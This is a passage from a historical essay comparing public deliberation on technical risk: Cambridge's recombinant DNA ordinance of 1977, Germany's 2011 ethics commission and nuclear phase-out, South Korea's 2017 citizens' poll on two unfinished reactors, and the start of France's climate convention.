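- Laboratories would check the purity of their bacteria and test the modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Laboratories would try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers, including in the gut.
- A city biohazards committee would oversee the work.

In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton judged the EK2 rule probably the most important of these. The board took it from a University of Michigan study. Hayes explained that members expected some experiments to move from P4 down to P3 and wanted one more precaution if that happened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, had only one reservation about the report, which was that he thought P3 containment combined with EK2 would be safe enough for P4 experiments.

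Some of the board's advice was beyond any city's power. The board wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that epidemiologists could look for diseases that take years to appear. It did not take up the ethics of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its charge. But it insisted that decisions about the balance of risks and benefits "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

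The council received the report on January 5, 1977. Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30. On February 7 the councillors passed 14 of 17 amendments to the draft ordinance, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. These included all eight of the board's proposals. Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban on the research failed. He then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance, but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed it.

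The council kept the substance of the board's advice and gave it legal force. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance prohibited any experiment for which NIH required more than P3 and EK2 containment, and it included a clause about rats and insects. If NIH later relaxed the containment for a type of experiment, the new city committee had to approve the work before it could go ahead in Cambridge. The ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those at private companies, which Congress never managed to bring under such rules.

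### Three passes, one of them disputed

The decision was quick, with the ordinance passing six months and a day after Sullivan announced the board on August 6. It was also binding, at least until an accident in 1978 described below.

It is more debatable whether the board was technically informed. Rae Goodell, who studied how scientists use publicity, argued in 1979 that it lacked the biological and technical expertise to assess the risk. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, draws on Goodell to argue that historians have turned Cambridge into a legend. The city had used citizens' committees before, and much of the public debate was scientists continuing an argument they had begun inside Harvard. But two scientists who disagreed about the research both praised the board. Meselson was impressed with its work, and so was the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research and said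 the board had educated itself and "exercised sober judgement".

The board had to decide whether the federal guidelines were good enough for Cambridge. Goodell's criticism would be decisive if the board had instead needed to estimate the danger from scratch. A hundred hours of testimony and discussion seems adequate for judging existing guidelines, so the decision also passes the second test.

Cambridge passed all three tests largely because the board's task was well defined. The board faced one yes-or-no question, whether P3 work could take place in the city. NIH's advisers had already spent over a year on the rules, so the board had only to add to them. If that time counted, Cambridge would fail the third test. The council could act on the board's advice at once, without persuading a legislature or a funder, because Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers to prevent anything that might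 injure public health.

Krimsky thought the episode answered skeptics who doubted that citizens could understand a complex technical debate and reach a sensible decision. In *Genetic Alchemy*, his 1984 history of the controversy, he wrote that the discovery of another way to decide mattered more than the outcome. Reviewers accused the book of bias because Krimsky had sat on the board, though Wald and Meselson had no such reason to praise it.

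Some researchers objected to the ordinance. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organize Asilomar, complained to the university's provost that it prohibited work that NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, conceded that no other locality he knew of had such prohibitions. But he had little sympathy, and suggested that if safe enough organisms did not exist, researchers had a reason to create them. The extra caution proved unnecessary. By the time Harvard's laboratory was finished, NIH had relaxed its rules so far that nobody ever used the laboratory for P3 experiments.

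### The recall of 1980

In 1978 the council passed an ordinance creating the post of health commissioner and accidentally repealed the DNA rules. Nobody noticed for about two years. The universities were still bound by their NIH grants, but a private company would have faced no rules. The mistake surfaced when Biogen, a Swiss-based biotechnology firm, asked about opening a laboratory in East Cambridge. In November 1980 the council re-enacted the ordinance and recalled the review board to study manufacturing with recombinant DNA, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*.

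Manufacturing raised questions that the board had not faced in 1976. University researchers generally grew less than ten liters of bacteria at a time, while even a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much and had to dispose of the waste. The board's inquiry found that wooden sewer pipes more than a century old served many buildings near Biogen's site and were notorious for leaking into basements. A panel of geneticists might well have missed this problem. Biogen undertook to sterilize its waste before releasing it.

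The city's biohazards committee developed a new ordinance for private firms, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci dissenting. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, companies had to share the cost of enforcement. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but had feared that an annual permit review could shut down an expensive plant, and the council settled for a yearly inspection. The company cared more about knowing the rules than about having lenient ones. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, trace how such a strict ordinance came to anchor the biotechnology industry in the city. The committee still exists. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version will stay in force in Cambridge.

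### An appointed board in one small city

Sullivan picked the board's members, so it was not a citizens' assembly. Two former politicians, two physicians, an engineer and an academic were not a fair sample of what was then a largely blue-collar city. Park and Thacher, who admired the result, warned that it depended on the outlook of one city manager and that other places could not count on the same luck. They did not expect random selection to solve the problem, because people drawn by lot might still defer to experts. The objection to a hand-picked board is strongest on the question of how much risk residents should bear for research, a value question the board could not avoid. The elected council voted on the answer, which supplied some of the authority the board lacked.

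The city's small size is a more serious limitation, because Cambridge could stop an experiment only within its own borders. Ackermann, who steered the board's proposals through the council, said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, they would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighboring town. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing that the city's rules would delay his research, used his connections at Biogen to carry out gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in England. If one of the feared organisms had escaped there and spread, the ordinance would not have protected the people of Cambridge. Before the hearings began, Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had said that people came to Harvard from all over every day, so if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world".

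## Germany's ethics commission on nuclear power, 2011

The residents' board in Cambridge had to judge how safe the laboratories were and how much risk the city should accept. In 2011 the German government gave those two questions to separate expert commissions. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, the Reactor Safety Commission tested how well Germany's 17 reactors would withstand a disaster. A new ethics commission considered whether the remaining risk was acceptable and what could replace nuclear power. Less than four months after the accident, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

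### From accident to law in 111 days

Germany had already changed its nuclear policy twice. In 2001 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens amended the atomic energy law so that the last reactors would close in the early 2020s. In the autumn of 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years, and hundreds of thousands of people protested, according to Miranda Schreurs (2014, in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*), a political scientist in Berlin who sat on the 2011 ethics commission.

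The accident came less than half a year after the extension. On March 12, 2011, Merkel said that German plants were safe but that there might still be something to learn (quoted in Janoska). Two days later, according to the German government (2012), the federal government and the premiers of the five states with reactors decided to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. Merkel also suspended the 2010 extension. Most of the other dates below come from the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*.

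| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11 | An earthquake and tsunami cripple Fukushima Daiichi |
| March 14 | Federal and state leaders agree on a safety review and the three-month shutdown |
| March 17 | The environment ministry commissions the review |
| March 22 | Merkel announces the ethics commission |
| April 4 | The ethics commission starts work |
| April 28 | It questions about 30 experts on live television |
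| May 17 | The Reactor Safety Commission presents its review |
| May 30 | The ethics commission reports, and the government announces closure by 2022 |
| June 6 | The cabinet approves the bills |
| June 30 | Parliament passes the phase-out law |
| August 6 | The law takes effect, and eight reactors lose their operating licenses |

The eighth reactor was Krümmel, near Hamburg, which had been out of service for some time. The law set closing dates between 2015 and 2022 for the remaining nine.

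### What two months of engineering could show

The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel that advises the environment ministry, had until mid-May to find out how far conditions could exceed each plant's design assumptions before the plant lost a vital function such as cooling. The commission called this margin robustness and graded it in three levels above a basic standard. For aircraft crashes, a plant met the lowest level if it could survive a hit from a small fighter jet such as the Starfighter, and the highest if it could survive a hit from a large airliner.

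The German plants did well on the two failures that had ruined Fukushima. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarizes the findings. A comparable tsunami was practically impossible in Germany, and every plant had more emergency generators than Fukushima, at least two of them protected against outside impacts. Aircraft were a bigger worry. The engineers found none of the 17 reactors sufficiently protected against a large airliner. The Local reported that the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, said four had no demonstrable protection against even a small plane, though he added that this weakness was already known.

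The engineers openly acknowledged what they had not had time to do. An English translation of their summary is attached to the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a campaign group's submission to American regulators. The engineers had postulated many of their grading criteria because deriving them from scientific analysis would have taken longer. They finished the criteria only after sending their questions to the plant operators, so some of the answers did not address them. They assumed without checking that each plant was in the condition its license required. They also considered it methodologically wrong to combine the grades into an overall score, so their work could not be used to rank the reactors by safety.

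The review did not recommend permanently closing the seven oldest reactors, according to UBA's *RSK publishes safety review report*, and Röttgen said its findings gave no reason for a mad rush out of nuclear power. Yet in late June the federal government told the public in a leaflet that both commissions thought an exit within a decade possible (Bundesregierung, 2011). The ministry's summary of the safety review contains no such finding. A test of how reactors withstand floods and power cuts could hardly have produced one, since the speed of an exit depends on how quickly other sources can replace the electricity.

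Other European countries allowed more time for testing their reactors, with final conclusions due in December (Ambassade de France, 2011). Germany also took part in these European tests in the second half of the year. The results, which came after parliament had voted, showed that German reactors had conservative and robust designs, with room for improvement.

### Two arguments for one conclusion

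*Germany's energy transition* (2011), the report of the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, began its case by conceding that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, only the perception of them. Perception had changed, it said, because the accident happened in a high-tech country, because nobody could say weeks later how far the damage would extend, and because the plant's designers had not allowed for such a tsunami. The last reason concerns more than perception, because it is evidence that official risk estimates can rest on false assumptions. Merkel made the same point in her June 9 address to parliament, *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (2011), when she said that the issue was whether anyone could rely on analyses of probability, not whether Germany would ever suffer such a tsunami.

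The members disagreed about how to weigh a very unlikely catastrophe. Engineers usually multiply the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. By that formula, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that 10,000 people will die equals one certain death a year. Some members rejected this calculation for nuclear power. They argued that the worst accident has no known limit in space or time, and that society cannot learn to prevent such accidents by having them, as it does with road accidents. They concluded that nobody is entitled to impose the possibility of such an accident on other people, however small that possibility is.

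Other members replied that every source of energy carries risks, so the only reasonable course is to compare those risks, taking both probability and damage into account. On this view, a country with poor alternatives might be right to keep its reactors, but Germany had good alternatives. The commission wrote that almost all scientific studies showed that renewable energy and greater efficiency posed lower risks to health and the environment than nuclear power.

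Both groups agreed on what to do, although the commission did not claim to have settled this dispute. They concluded that Germany should stop using its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them in an environmentally, economically and socially acceptable way. They thought this could happen within ten years, perhaps sooner. They recommended that the 8.5 gigawatts already offline stay off, since Germany had managed without it that spring. An annual review would determine when each remaining plant could close.

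Schreurs recalls another calculation from the meetings. If each reactor has a severe accident once in 10,000 years, the world's 430 or so reactors will have one about every 25 years, the interval between Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is a powerful argument against nuclear power worldwide but a much weaker one for closing Germany's 17 reactors. At the same rate, those reactors would have averaged one severe accident in almost 600 years, and closing them would still have left Germans living near reactors in France and other neighboring countries.

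The comparative argument also depends heavily on what replaces the reactors. The commission warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel or buy nuclear power from its neighbors. Ten days later Merkel told parliament that Germany had to finish about 10 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants already under construction, and would need at least 10 and more likely 20 gigawatts on top of that within a decade. The commission considered fossil fuels less risky than nuclear power, though by a smaller margin than renewables and only if Germany kept to its climate targets. This judgment about fossil fuels was the weakest part of its case, and later studies of air pollution are directly relevant to it.

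### Whether the commission decided anything

Merkel chose the 17 members. Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister from her own party, and Matthias Kleiner, who led the country's main research funder, chaired the commission. The other members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, former politicians, the head of the chemical company BASF and several academics, among them the sociologist Ulrich Beck, known for his work on risk. No ordinary citizens took part, unlike in South Korea's vote on two unfinished reactors six years later. Merkel also left out the nuclear industry and environmental groups. Schreurs thinks Merkel may have wanted to avoid ideological argument, and reports that the head of a foundation close to the Greens apparently declined a seat because environmentalists were left out.

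Critics on both left and right have said that the commission supplied reasons for a choice Merkel had already made. From the left, Markus Ströhlein wrote in *Das Restrisiko aktualisieren* that a government facing an especially tricky decision sets up an ethics commission to provide the ideological trimmings. The Warsaw research institute OSW noted at the time, in *Niemcy* (2011), that Merkel had announced the commission just before two state elections, to show willingness to talk and to blunt the opposition's criticism. In one of them, on March 27, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for decades, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. Wettmann (2011) adds a longer-term motive in *Germany's withdrawal from nuclear energy*. Merkel's coalition partner, the Free Democrats, was collapsing, so she might need the Greens or Social Democrats to stay in power after 2013.

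The most detailed criticism came ten years later from André Thess, a professor of energy storage in Stuttgart. Thess (2021) argued in *Energiewende* that the commission's task had not been open-ended and that its eight professors had done no proper risk analysis. He wrote in an open letter to them that they had apparently let politicians co-opt them and had delivered the expected result. Thess told Lausitzmagazin (2022) that Kleiner rejected this in a very short email, while another professor on the commission responded thoughtfully and self-critically. Thess did not name the second professor, and Thess himself favors nuclear power as a climate technology, so the anecdote is weak evidence of what the members privately thought.

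One can also argue that the outcome was open. DW's *Nuclear ethics* (2011) reported that on March 22 Merkel would not say whether the closed reactors would restart. Her coalition was still divided at the end of May. According to DW's *No delay* (2011), the economy minister feared blackouts and wanted one or two reactors kept in reserve, and a leading Social Democrat doubted that Merkel could persuade her partners to accept the commission's timetable. Schreurs describes long and intense meetings. The head of BASF warned the commission that a faster transition would be very expensive for industry, but he signed the unanimous report. The report did not require anyone to reject nuclear power on principle, so lifelong supporters could accept it without admitting that the protesters had been right.

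The timing supports the critics. Merkel had shut the oldest reactors before the commission existed, and her coalition was due to agree on a timetable on May 29, the day before the commission reported. She told parliament that Fukushima had changed her mind, and thanked the commissions for the work on which the bills were based. She also dropped much of the flexibility the members had recommended. They had wanted the annual review to guide the closures and an independent parliamentary commissioner to oversee the review. Merkel told parliament that the exit itself was settled and that the government would conduct the review. The commission probably contributed most by broadening support for the law, which passed with a large majority, though nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the commission.

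The commission's report was advisory, but parliament followed it with a law that bound every operator, passed 87 days after the commission began work and well within the twelve-month limit. Technical evidence only partly informed the decision. The engineers' findings were useful but gave no particular reason to close all the reactors. The comparison with other energy sources did give a reason, but it received much less scrutiny. That comparison was mainly a technical question, although it was assigned to the ethics commission.

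### The courts and the bill

In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the state had acted unlawfully when it ordered the energy company RWE to temporarily shut its two reactors at Biblis. Officials had not given the company a hearing or met the atomic energy law's conditions for such an order. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand.

The phase-out law fared better. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had been free to speed up the exit after Fukushima even without new evidence of danger in Germany. In effect, the judges let parliament act on the changed view of risk that the ethics commission had described, whereas officials ordering an immediate stop had needed specific legal grounds. But the court also ruled that the state owed companies something for electricity they had a right to generate and no longer could, and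 for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2020 it found parliament's first attempt at a remedy inadequate. The following year the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion:

- Vattenfall: €1.425 billion
- RWE: €880 million
- EnBW: €80 million
- E.ON: €42.5 million

The settlement also ended an international arbitration case that Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state, had brought against Germany. Most of the money, including all of Vattenfall's share, compensated the companies for electricity-generation allowances from the first phase-out law that they could no longer use. Only about €140 million was for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

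### What replaced the reactors

The harm to health was probably much larger. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how they would have run without the closures. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and in 2022 they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of their study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet estimated about 19,200 early deaths in total. WePlanet's *Deutschlands Atomausstieg* wrongly claims that this is five times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl; some published estimates run to tens of thousands. The campaigners' case does not depend on that comparison, because even 1,100 deaths a year is a great harm to accept for removing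 a risk of one severe accident in several centuries.

Defenders of the phase-out have two good replies. First, under the 2001 law the last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s anyway, so a study that assumes they would have kept running measures the cost of abandoning nuclear power, not just the cost of the 2011 decision. Second, European emissions trading caps the total carbon dioxide from power plants and heavy industry, so when German plants emit more, the price of permits rises and others have to emit less. Wettmann expected this to raise electricity prices across Europe. However, the cap does not cover soot and other local pollution, which cause most of the estimated deaths.

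Schreurs argues more broadly that the transition would cost less in the long run than continued dependence on fossil fuels. Renewables supplied 23 percent of Germany's electricity by 2012, up from about 5 percent in 1998. But Germany could have built the same wind and solar plants and closed coal plants before nuclear ones. The ethics commission's principle of replacing the riskier source with the safer one would have supported that order if its members had judged coal the greater danger to health.

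The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Friedrich Merz, from Merkel's party, became chancellor in May 2025. His coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no plan to revive conventional nuclear power. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear energy a strategic mistake. Merz said the same day that he personally agreed and regretted the German exit, but that it was "irreversible". His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, wants to look at small modular reactors, a newer type, but has ruled out returning to the old plants.

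In *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler*, published in a nuclear industry journal, Peters and Klute (2026) dispute that the exit is irreversible. They point out that parliament could lift the ban on new plants by amending the atomic energy law. However, that would not bring back the closed reactors. The laws of 2001 and 2010 were easier to undo because the reactors were still there.

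## South Korea's citizens' vote on two unfinished reactors, 2017

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, won office in May 2017 promising to phase out nuclear power and to scrap two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, already under construction in the southeastern city of Ulsan. Instead of cancelling them, he halted the work for three months while a panel of several hundred citizens, chosen by lottery, considered whether it should resume. This was a narrower question than the one Germany's ethics commission had reported on six years earlier. The panel voted to finish the reactors, and Moon accepted its decision.

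### Why Moon asked

In 2017 South Korea's 24 reactors generated about a third of its electricity. The Fukushima accident and a scandal over falsified safety documents for reactor parts had unsettled the public. In 2016 the strongest earthquake ever recorded in the country struck less than 50 kilometers from the Shin-Kori site. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometers of the plant, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima Daiichi, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Kim and Bae (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, note that all but one of the five main presidential candidates in 2017 promised to move away from nuclear power.

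Cancelling the two reactors would have been expensive. Officially, they were 28.8 percent complete, though only 10.4 percent counting construction work alone. The builders had already spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), and The Diplomat reported that ending the project would bring the total loss to an estimated $2.3 billion. The workers' union and many local residents wanted construction to continue.

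On June 19 Moon said he would seek a social consensus on the two reactors and follow whatever the public decided. The cabinet agreed on June 27 to stop construction and set up a committee. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run company building the reactors, confirmed the halt on July 14, a day later than planned because of union protests.

The government set a narrow question. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), who interviewed people on both sides for *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, report that anti-nuclear groups would have preferred a debate on whether the country should use nuclear power at all. Officials did not consult these groups about the agenda or the three-month limit. One interviewee said the limit was set because the energy ministry had to finish its long-term electricity plan that autumn.

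### The committee and the lottery

The committee had nine members: a chair, plus two people each from the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, survey statistics, and conflict management. It ran the process but did not vote on the reactors. The government gave both sides the list of candidates for the committee and let them name anyone they wanted to exclude.

The committee used a deliberative poll, a method devised by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, let its members study and discuss the issue, and survey them again. Unlike members of many citizens' assemblies, they do not have to agree on a text, because the result is a count of their answers. Before the panel met, Fishkin argued in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that whether to finish the reactors was partly a question of values.

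Pollsters divided the adult population into 160 groups by region, sex and age, and interviewed 20,006 people by telephone. Of these, 5,047 agreed to join the deliberation, according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021). Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, puts the number at 5,981. The committee drew 500 of the volunteers at random, matching the sample by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors, and deliberately included people who were undecided. The orientation day drew 478 of them, and 471 stayed to the end, a very high rate for a process that required a month of homework.

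Anti-nuclear groups had asked for extra seats for young people and for residents of areas near nuclear plants, but the government refused. In a country of about 51 million, a proportional panel of 471 would include fewer than 40 people living within 30 kilometers of the reactors. Proportional representation is a fair way to find out what the country wants, but it is harder to defend as a way to decide who should bear the risk of an accident.

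### The quarrel over the briefing book

On September 28 the committee mailed participants a 70-page book. The committee wrote two chapters, on the process and on nuclear power in general, and each camp wrote one making its case. In half the copies, chosen at random, the camps' chapters were in reverse order.

Fishkin had recommended that an advisory group check such material for balance and accuracy. Participedia reports that in Korea a panel of nuclear experts checked the figures, but nobody reviewed arguments without figures. The pro-completion side complained the same day in a Korean Nuclear Society press release, *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017). It said it had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter, and that the opponents had accepted two and allowed footnotes on five. The other 12 passages, it said, went to participants unchanged.

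Some of these disputes were less clear-cut than the society made them sound. The opponents had written that evacuating people to more than 20 kilometers from the plant would take over 22 hours. The society objected that the simulation behind this figure had 1.7 million people leaving in private cars with no traffic control. It offered the operator's estimate of five and a half hours, but that covered only 158,000 people in a smaller zone. The two estimates were not comparable, and a lay reader would have needed someone to explain that.

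The society also asked for the deletion of a claim that it largely conceded. The opponents had pointed out that the reactors' environmental assessment did not cover a severe accident like Fukushima. The society replied that the rules at the time excluded such accidents, and that a later assessment would include them. Participants might reasonably have wanted to know both facts.

### Online lessons and a weekend in Cheonan

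Between September 21 and October 7, the committee released 11 video lectures. One explained the process, and each camp recorded five, covering safety, electricity supply, the effect on industry, the outlook for energy policy, and closing arguments. On average, 92 percent of the participants watched them. Participants could also question experts from both camps.

The panel then met in Cheonan on October 13–15 for four sessions: the general case for each side, safety and the environment, economics, and a final discussion. In each session the two camps gave presentations, and participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Every group then asked each camp one question. The camp had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two to rebut, and the first camp had one more to reply.

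This gave advocates a bigger role than Fishkin had recommended. He wanted experts only to answer the groups' questions and not give speeches, so that participants would decide what to discuss.

### How opinion moved

The committee polled four times.

| Poll | Date in 2017 | Who answered | What they had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | August 25 – September 9 | 20,006 people by telephone | Nothing |
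| Second | September 16 | Panel members at the orientation | Joined the panel |
| Third | October 13 | 471 panel members | Received the book and online lessons |
| Fourth | October 15 | The same 471 | Spent the weekend in discussion |

In the final count, 59.5 percent (about 280 people) favored finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent (about 191) favored abandoning them. The gap was far larger than the margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said support for completion had risen from poll to poll in every age group, most sharply among people in their 20s and 30s.

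Most of the late shift in opinion came from undecided participants. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) calculated in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that about 130 participants had no settled view when the weekend began and only about 13 were still undecided at the end. So almost 120 people made up their minds in three days, more than the final gap of 89 votes between the two sides, and most of them chose to complete the reactors.

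Polls of the general public suggest that this shift came from the deliberation rather than from a wider change in public opinion. Shortly before the result, The Korea Post reported a survey in which 43.8 percent wanted to abandon the project and 43.2 percent wanted to resume it.

It is less clear what about the deliberation changed people's minds. A Korean Nuclear Society official credited accurate information with easing participants' worries, and the participants evidently did study. But *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning deepened the political divide. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness* found that participants who thought the process fair were more likely to change their opinions. Perceived fairness may have made them more open to doing so, but changing their opinions may also have led them to judge the process as fairer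 afterward.

### The second vote

The committee also asked about the future share of nuclear power. Here 53.2 percent wanted to reduce it, 35.5 percent wanted to keep it as it was, and 9.7 percent wanted to expand it.

Many commentators concluded that the typical participant wanted to finish these two reactors and then move away from nuclear power. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki 2018) offers a sensible version of this reading, in which participants wanted less nuclear power but saw no replacement ready yet. Some participants must have thought this, but the totals guarantee only that at least 12.7 percent of the panel, about 60 people, voted for both completion and reduction. Everyone else in the two majorities could have voted for just one of them. A weakness of counting separate answers instead of asking the group to agree on a text is that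 a panel can support a compromise that few of its members hold.

### A promise in place of a law

The panel could only make a recommendation. The government set up the committee by a regulation issued on July 17, but neither the committee nor the panel had any legal power over the reactors, which the nuclear regulator had approved a year earlier. The vote therefore fails the first of the three tests and is a clear case of promised adoption. It passes the second test, though participants had to sort out some of the technical disputes for themselves. It easily passes the third test, which concerns time, because the committee reported 88 days after its members took office.

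Moon kept the promise within two days. On October 22 he announced that construction would resume and asked supporters of his election pledge to accept the outcome, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Several features of the process made it hard for him to do otherwise. He had said in June that he would treat the result as a decision, not as advice, and his office had repeated this. The question had two possible answers, so nobody could dispute what the panel meant. The date was fixed, so he could not wait for public interest to fade. The margin also happened to be wide. The losing side could have called a 51 to 49 vote a draw, since it would have been within the margin of error.

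A leader who promises to respect a panel's advice may still not follow it, as a later case on the island of Jeju showed. A similar panel there advised against letting a for-profit hospital open. The governor said he would respect the advice, but then gave the hospital a conditional permit. Kim and Bae compared the two cases and concluded that the content of the advice mattered as well as the procedure. The Jeju panel's advice contradicted an established policy and would have meant abandoning a hospital that was ready to open. The Shin-Kori panel advised Moon to let existing work continue, and in its second vote it endorsed his wider policy.

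Huang and colleagues go further and argue that the poll was a tool of the governing party. Either result would have suited Moon. A vote to cancel the reactors would have fulfilled his pledge with public backing, and a vote to finish them let him drop an expensive promise without taking the blame. They are probably right about the incentives. But a politician who would be content with either result is also much more likely to keep a promise to accept it, which helps explain why the process worked.

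The losing side mostly accepted the result too. Jung reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that many environmental groups said they respected it, while drawing attention to the 53.2 percent. The opposition parties attacked Moon for wasting money on the halt, which the company estimated had cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

### Was the choice a fair one?

Critics objected that the money already spent pushed participants toward completion. Strictly, that money should not have counted, since it was gone whatever the panel decided. But it was reasonable to consider that cancellation would bring further losses and that finishing a partly paid-for reactor costs less than building another power plant from scratch. Kim, Lee and Ngumo found that participants who valued a stable and cheap electricity supply tended to choose completion, while those who put safety and the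 environment first tended to choose cancellation. The money already spent was not among the six factors they analyzed, so their results cannot show how many people voted for completion just to avoid wasting it.

Other commentators thought the panel was instead under pressure to reject the reactors, because the government had stopped construction before consulting it and so seemed to favor that answer. Officials also kept restating their anti-nuclear position while the panel deliberated. If this pressure had any effect, it was not enough to change the outcome.

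Outside the meeting rooms, the nuclear side had more money, more experts and a friendlier press than its opponents, and had been making its case to the public for years. Inside, the rules gave both sides the same number of lectures and the same speaking time. This could reduce the nuclear side's advantage but not remove it, because a side with more specialists can prepare better answers. The nuclear side also felt unfairly treated. On the day of the result, its representatives welcomed the vote but regretted unverified data and restrictions on experts taking part (Korean Nuclear Society, 2017).

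Lack of time is the most convincing complaint, and many participants made it themselves. An hour divided among nine or ten people leaves each about six minutes, and the groups spent part of that hour agreeing on their questions. Longer sessions would have been cheap and would not have delayed the result. Extending the whole process would have been a harder choice, because each extra month of the halt would have cost around 33 billion won, and nobody knows whether a slower panel would have voted differently.

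### The reactors and nuclear policy since 2017

Moon's government used the second vote at once, publishing a plan on October 24, 2017, to cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. A year later, after Taiwanese voters had rejected a similar policy, 210 professors and opposition legislators proposed a referendum on abolishing the phase-out. The government refused. It had let the public decide about two reactors but kept the decision on the phase-out for itself, which supports Huang and colleagues' complaint that officials chose what the public could settle.

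Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed the phase-out after taking office in 2022. By October 2025, members of parliament were questioning the energy minister about a plan to build two new reactors, according to The Asia Business Daily. The panel's preference for less nuclear power came with no deadline or defined action, so a new government could drop it.

After the vote, the company resumed building Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which it renamed Saeul 3 and 4 in 2022. The reactors were originally due to start operating in March 2021 and March 2022, but by late 2025 the company expected to finish the project in November 2026. The three-month halt caused little of that delay. Stronger earthquake protection and changes to the wastewater system added much more.

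The panel had settled whether to build the reactors, but the nuclear regulator still had to decide whether they were safe to run. The Asia Business Daily reported that the regulator's commissioners postponed a decision on Saeul 3's operating license on December 19, 2025, and asked for more data on severe accidents and on designs that can withstand an aircraft impact. The two camps had argued about both subjects in the briefing book eight years earlier.

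## France's citizens' convention on climate, 2019–2021

The South Korean panel had to decide the future of two reactors. Two years later, President Emmanuel Macron of France gave about 150 people, also chosen by lottery, the much larger task of working out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They held seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and adopted 149 proposals. Parliament turned some of these into a law in August 2021, after the members had given the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

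### What "without filter" meant

In November 2018 protesters in yellow vests began occupying roundabouts across France. They objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit on country roads, and tax cuts that benefited the rich. Macron responded with a program of local debates. In April 2019, after activists had pressed for something more lasting, he announced a citizens' convention on climate.

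The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body, ran the convention. According to the CESE, Macron promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct application by regulation. In return, he wanted texts that were ready to enact.

This promise was weaker than it sounded. Parliament could still amend or reject a proposal it received unfiltered, so Macron had guaranteed the members a hearing but no particular result. Moon Jae-in had promised to treat his panel's answer as the decision. Macron could have made the same promise for regulations, which a French government issues on its own, but not for laws. Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), a paper by two of the organizers, also describes the promise as covering only the most fully developed proposals. Berghmans (2024), who observed the convention as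 a researcher, calls the mandate ambiguous and thinks one could argue that filters were right.

### How the members wrote 149 proposals

*"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) is the joint account of thirty social scientists who followed the sessions. The organizers generated 300,000 random telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 who together resembled the population in age, sex, education, region and occupation. Some dropped out and others replaced them. In all, 159 people officially took part, and 104 of them attended every session. Unlike the South Korean organizers, the French organizers did not match members to the public by their opinions on the issue, and the members were somewhat more worried about the environment than the average citizen.

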